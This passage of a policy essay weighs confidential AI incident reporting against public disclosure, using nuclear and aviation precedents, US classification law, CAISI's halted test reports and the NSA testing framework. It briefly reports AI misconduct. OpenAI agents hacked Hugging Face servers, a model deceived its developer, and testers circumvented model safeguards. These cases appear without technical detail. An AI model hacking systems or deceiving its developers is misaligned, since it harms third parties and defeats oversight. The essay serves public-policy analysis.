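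Aviation's ASRS gives people who report incidents some immunity from penalties. AI engineers have no equivalent, and OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers over outside contacts suggests that they may have more to lose than gain by reporting. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill, introduced by Senator Mark Warner in July, that would create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents. If the system accepted reports from individual employees, removed their names and protected them from dismissal, it could collect reports of failures that no company would disclose to a competitor. Removing names would work less well than in aviation, where thousands of pilots use the same runway. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so readers could often guess which one a report described.

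Insurance is the easiest condition to copy in principle. An insurer could charge less to a developer that shares incidents and lets others inspect it. However, Anthropic has warned that it may be unable to buy adequate insurance against a catastrophe, and the nuclear industry had to create its own insurer.

### What the public loses

Confidential sharing can leave outsiders uninformed. Members might deal with a dangerous pattern among themselves and then tell lawmakers that voluntary sharing works, and outsiders couldn't check that claim. Even the text of the Forum's agreement isn't public, as a commenter complains in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't see whether or how members enforce it.

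In 1984 a project of the consumer group Public Citizen asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for its copies of reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The resulting court case lasted until 1992, when a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep the reports secret because companies had provided them voluntarily and did not normally publish such material. INPO's plant reviews are still not available to the public, including people who live near the plants.

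Supporters of confidentiality reply that without it, there may be no report at all. They argue that utilities would write less frank reviews if newspapers could print them, and that pilots wouldn't admit mistakes under their own names. The commenter makes a similar case for AI, arguing that company lawyers and press officers might let researchers send worrying results to other developers even when they would never approve publication, because sharing privately carries less risk of bad publicity.

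The case for confidential sharing is persuasive where it adds to public reporting. US nuclear plants must report significant events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which publishes most of the reports, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates airline crashes and publishes its findings. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Aviation Safety Reporting System add a confidential channel for candid details and near misses. In AI, state laws send the few mandatory reports to officials in confidence, and most of the incidents of 2026 fell below the reporting thresholds. A confidential sharing group would therefore be the only formal channel for many incidents, which makes the objection that it keeps them from the public much stronger.

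Confidential sharing also doesn't inform victims. The Philadelphia police and the Australian health department will never be members of the Frontier Model Forum, so they wouldn't have learned what had happened from a warning to Google or Meta. Developers that share incidents with each other should still have a duty to tell victims.

The Forum reasonably argues that a company will share less if sharing automatically triggers a report to regulators. But if sharing exempted the company from reporting, members could share their worst incidents with the Forum to avoid reporting them to regulators. A neutral rule would apply the same reporting requirements to an incident whether or not the company had told its competitors.

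Each year, the Forum could also publish how many incident reports members exchanged, how many members sent none, and how many repairs followed. This would not expose anyone, and the ASRS has published far more for decades. If members knew that only one of the six had sent nothing, they would have a reason to question it, which would make them more likely to notice a withheld report.

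## Government secrecy over AI incidents and findings

A developer that warns a rival in confidence can usually still publish its own account later, but it may lose that choice if the finding passes through the US government. Some laws let officials forbid a company to disclose what it knows, while others only let an agency keep its own copy of the information private.

### When a company's finding becomes secret

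Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs most classified information. It lets an authorized official classify information only if the government owns, produces, commissions or controls it. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as intelligence methods or scientific matters related to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage its release could cause.

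OpenAI's logs of the Hugging Face attack probably don't meet the first condition, because the company made them on its own computers for its own purposes. An agency that received a copy could classify its own analysis, but OpenAI could still publish the original. But when a company tests its model on questions that the government supplies, the results may reveal the questions, so officials can classify them. Employees with security clearances have signed agreements not to disclose such material. If one of them later saw the same behavior in the company's own logs, it could be hard to prove that the discovery was independent.

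The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders can rarely enforce that rule, because they would need to see the information to know that someone had broken it.

The Atomic Energy Act goes further, treating all data on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel as "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it, even if no official has ever seen it. If an AI model combined public facts into a workable weapon design, the developer's logs would contain restricted data. In 1979 the government won a court order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so higher courts never decided how far the rule applies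 to private research.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret, even if the government paid for none of the work. About 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. An AI developer can avoid one by not applying for a patent, and few AI incidents involve anything patentable.

| Rule | What it covers | Can it stop a company from publishing its own finding? |
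|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Information the government owns, produces, commissions or controls | Only if the finding draws on government information or work |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons data, whoever produced it | Yes, though courts have barely tested this |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | Yes, for the invention |
| Export controls | Listed technology that reaches foreigners | Sometimes |
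| Contracts | Whatever the company agreed to | Yes |
| Exemptions from freedom-of-information law | Records that agencies hold | No |
| Confidentiality clauses in state AI laws | Reports that state agencies hold | No |

Export controls can discourage a private warning more than a public one. Under Commerce Department rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export, even inside the United States, but making it public generally doesn't. A cautious lawyer might therefore stop an engineer from sending technical details to a British evaluator.

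### Test results that stopped appearing

The Commerce Department's testing center opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and asked it to lead "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

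The center used to publish specific results. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart reported that testers had usually got around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that OpenAI's o1 had solved 45% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. Companies could also publish what the center told them. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found a way for an attacker to take over the computer ChatGPT agent was using, and said it had fixed the problem within one business day.

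In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. It had published detailed results for only a small fraction of them. CAISI also said that developers often supplied models with weakened safeguards and that the agreements allowed testing in classified environments. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements, so all five leading US developers were now taking part.

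A month later, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order. They also told it to remove the May announcement, but it kept testing models internally, as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* found that the center had not resumed publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said its managers had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

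The center still advises developers, for example by helping write the October guidance on incidents, but outsiders no longer see its independent test results. By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute published an account in July of misbehavior by its own test agents.

The instruction stopped the reports without anything being classified. Tom's Hardware notes that the center has no permanent legal standing, which leaves its staff little ground for refusing. The center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also never released a report on an October 2024 conference where researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. One of the systems was built on Meta's Llama. NIST finished the report near the end of the Biden administration and reportedly withheld it because it might conflict with the new administration's policies (Metaverse Post's *NIST’s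 Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025)).

### The nuclear tests

A developer can't easily test on its own whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Staff without clearances may not know whether an answer is correct, and a correct answer may be restricted data. In 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains US warheads, and NNSA specialists tested Claude in a top secret environment.

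Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 says that the company does not publish the results of the NNSA's tests and receives only high-level metrics and guidance from the agency. Anthropic therefore may not know exactly what its own model got right. These results are the closest thing to a publicly known classified finding about a commercial AI model. There is no publicly confirmed case of the government classifying anything a developer had discovered about its model without official help.

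The NNSA let Anthropic act on the findings by giving it a list of warning signs that a conversation is about building a weapon. The list was controlled but not classified, an Anthropic employee told *Wired*, so engineers without clearances could use it to build an automatic filter. In a test on artificial conversations, the filter caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum. Outsiders still can't judge how much danger the filter removes, because they don't know what Claude could do without it.

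### The June 2026 order

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), extended secret testing to AI models' hacking skills. It tells security agencies to build a classified process for measuring these skills, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that it does not authorize a licensing requirement.

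Companies can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In practice, a company can probably decline to hand over an unreleased model, but it can't stop the NSA from testing one that is on sale. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its model scored.

The order also calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure rules. Its wording suggests that they mainly protect companies from leaks by officials, but the detailed terms are in a separate framework that the White House finished in August. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It is not classified, but a White House official said that "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI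 framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reports that the large companies invited to the White House accepted the arrangement, while much of the industry doesn't know which models it covers. The Next Web calls the result a de facto gate that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge. A small developer could invest heavily in a model without knowing that officials would want to examine it first.

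Mills learned some of the framework's contents from people at the August meetings. The framework covers only closed models and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. OpenAI had no plan to release the prototype that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face, so that model would have fallen outside the framework. In September, Mills also reported that the framework has no public standard for reporting incidents.

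### Incident reports and the intelligence agencies

Jay Clayton leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force and is also the director of national intelligence. He wants companies' conversations with the government to be "candid and comprehensive" and has said the public wants to know that the government is "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk (2026)). It is unclear how much of what companies report the public would see.

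Sending an incident report to an intelligence official doesn't make it classified, and the company can still publish its own account. But officials may ask the company to wait, for example while they look for the same flaw elsewhere. Who hears about the incident next also depends partly on who receives the report. Geller (2026) notes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, was missing from the new project. CISA routinely warns hospitals and utilities about threats, whereas intelligence agencies usually keep what they know secret.

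Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the task force's leadership shows that the administration is treating model safety as a matter for executive secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Of the incidents known so far, the false police tip and the visa applications had little to do with military secrets.

### How secrecy changes the company's choice

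Government secrecy can make a company more willing to report. Hoefer observes that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor, so a company has less to fear from writing honestly if it trusts officials to keep the report private.

Companies may not trust officials. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the two went to court, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer in that position might prefer to publish information so that the government can't use it selectively.

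Suppose developers make ten serious findings a year that would help others protect themselves, and they report two if reports are public and seven if reports are secret. Secret reporting then does more good only if each secret report does more than 2/7, or about 29%, as much good as a public one. If a law and outside checks raised the number of public reports to five, that threshold would rise to about 71%.

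Suppose that four other developers have the same fault as the one that reports it. Secret reports do them no good if officials warn none of them, and each does about half as much good as a public report if officials warn two. In the second case, secret reporting is better than the voluntary public system but worse than the system with a law and outside checks.

State regulators and allied governments may not receive the warning either. Few state employees have security clearances, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. State limits on sharing can also keep information from federal officials. Arnold and Llerena argue that most of the expense of a report comes from producing it, so officials should pass it to whoever can act on it. They note that Article 78(5) of the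 EU's AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements.

Government secrecy can also give a company an official reason to tell nobody outside the government. In April 2024, AT&T learned that hackers had taken call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department twice decided that national security or public safety justified a delay, and AT&T told the public in July, 84 days after learning of the theft. The rule that allowed this is fairly careful, because the attorney general must approve each delay and each has a time limit. An AI developer that keeps quiet about an incident after an official's informal request has no such deadline, and outsiders can't tell whether the official or the company wanted the silence.

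Government secrecy can also deprive victims of evidence. After a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilian engineers sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report because the plane had carried secret equipment, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted this refusal without reading the report. When a victim's daughter found the declassified report in 2000, it contained no details of the equipment but described maintenance failures. An appeals court declined to reopen the case, reasoning that officials could have been protecting details of the plane and its mission. The same rule might help a company whose AI agent damaged a stranger's server during a classified test.

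### The process for software flaws

The US government already has a way to decide whether to reveal a dangerous technical finding. When an agency discovers a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker, so the maker can fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, a board from about ten departments and agencies weighs these options. It includes the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments, which have to defend civilian systems, as well as the CIA and the NSA. The NSA also provides the board's staff. The charter favors disclosure in most cases and requires the board to reconsider every flaw it keeps secret at least once a year.

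The public record of how the US government handles security flaws is incomplete. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but did not say how long it had used them first. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had earlier decided to keep secret, but it did not publish how many it still held.

Software flaws that a government keeps secret can also be stolen. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tools. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool for exploiting the flaw in April. In May the WannaCry attack used that tool to disable more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Many victims hadn't installed the fix, but they would have had years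 to do so if the NSA had warned Microsoft earlier.

The process's charter lets agreements with private companies limit what the government reveals, a gap that is likely to matter for AI. In 2016 the FBI paid for a tool to unlock a terrorist's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details. An agency could similarly accept an AI test under terms that leave it unable to warn anyone about the results.

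AI testing will also uncover ordinary software flaws. OpenAI told the software's maker in early July about the flaw its agents had used. If the NSA had found the same flaw while benchmarking a model, officials could have considered keeping it secret.

As far as is publicly known, no comparable board decides whether to release findings about the models themselves. The June order makes the NSA director consult other officials about which models are covered, but it sets no presumption in favor of disclosure and no date for reviewing what stays secret. The argument for secrecy is also often weaker for these findings than for software flaws. A spy agency can use a flaw in Windows, but it gains little from hiding that a commercial model deceives its developer.

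### What the Moynihan Commission found

In 1997, a bipartisan commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan told Congress that government secrecy is a form of regulation, but one whose extent and content the public can't know. The NSA's classified threshold is an example, because a company can be subject to it without being able to read it.

The commission estimated that about two million federal employees and another million people in industry could classify information, mostly by copying secrets into new documents. Employees risk punishment for classifying too little but rarely for classifying too much. The commission recommended putting the system into law, weighing the benefit to the public before classifying anything, and normally releasing information after ten years. Congress did not pass a general classification law. Under a 1995 presidential order, officials already had to mark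 information for release after ten years when they couldn't set an earlier date, with exceptions for more sensitive material. The orders of 2003 and 2009 kept that rule.

Ten years is too long to keep most AI findings secret. If the results of testing a 2026 model were released in 2036, they would be useful to historians but not to anyone deciding whether to rely on that model.

Moynihan's favorite example was a secret that officials kept from each other. Starting in the 1940s, an Army project called Venona decoded Soviet messages that exposed Soviet spies in the United States. Moynihan concluded from an FBI memo that the Army had never told President Truman about the messages directly. Historians disagree about how much Truman knew. The public did not see the messages until 1995, after decades of argument about whether the spies had existed.

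AI has become a reason for withholding records of failure. In July 2026 the Pentagon removed 25 years of unclassified weapons test reports from its public website because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into a picture of US weaknesses (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). The worry is reasonable, but the public also learned from those reports that expensive weapons didn't work. The same argument could justify withholding almost any detailed account of an AI incident.

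### Findings that are recipes

Some findings should stay secret. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, described how they had made an AI system designed to avoid toxic drugs seek toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and some it predicted would be deadlier. The researchers did not publish the list of molecules.

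The government also has a good reason to hide test questions. If the NSA published its hacking benchmark, developers could train models to pass or fail it, and foreign governments would learn which attacks worried the agency. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some secrecy may be unavoidable. But the need to protect test questions doesn't justify secrecy about the unclassified framework, or about a model's overall result unless that result would itself help an attacker.

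California's SB 53 separates the two fairly well in the documents it makes developers publish. A company may remove details to protect national security, public safety or trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. If federal testers followed the same rule, the center could list each of its 40 or more evaluations with the developer, the date, the danger tested for and the reason for withholding the rest. It might have to leave out the developer's name for unreleased models until release.
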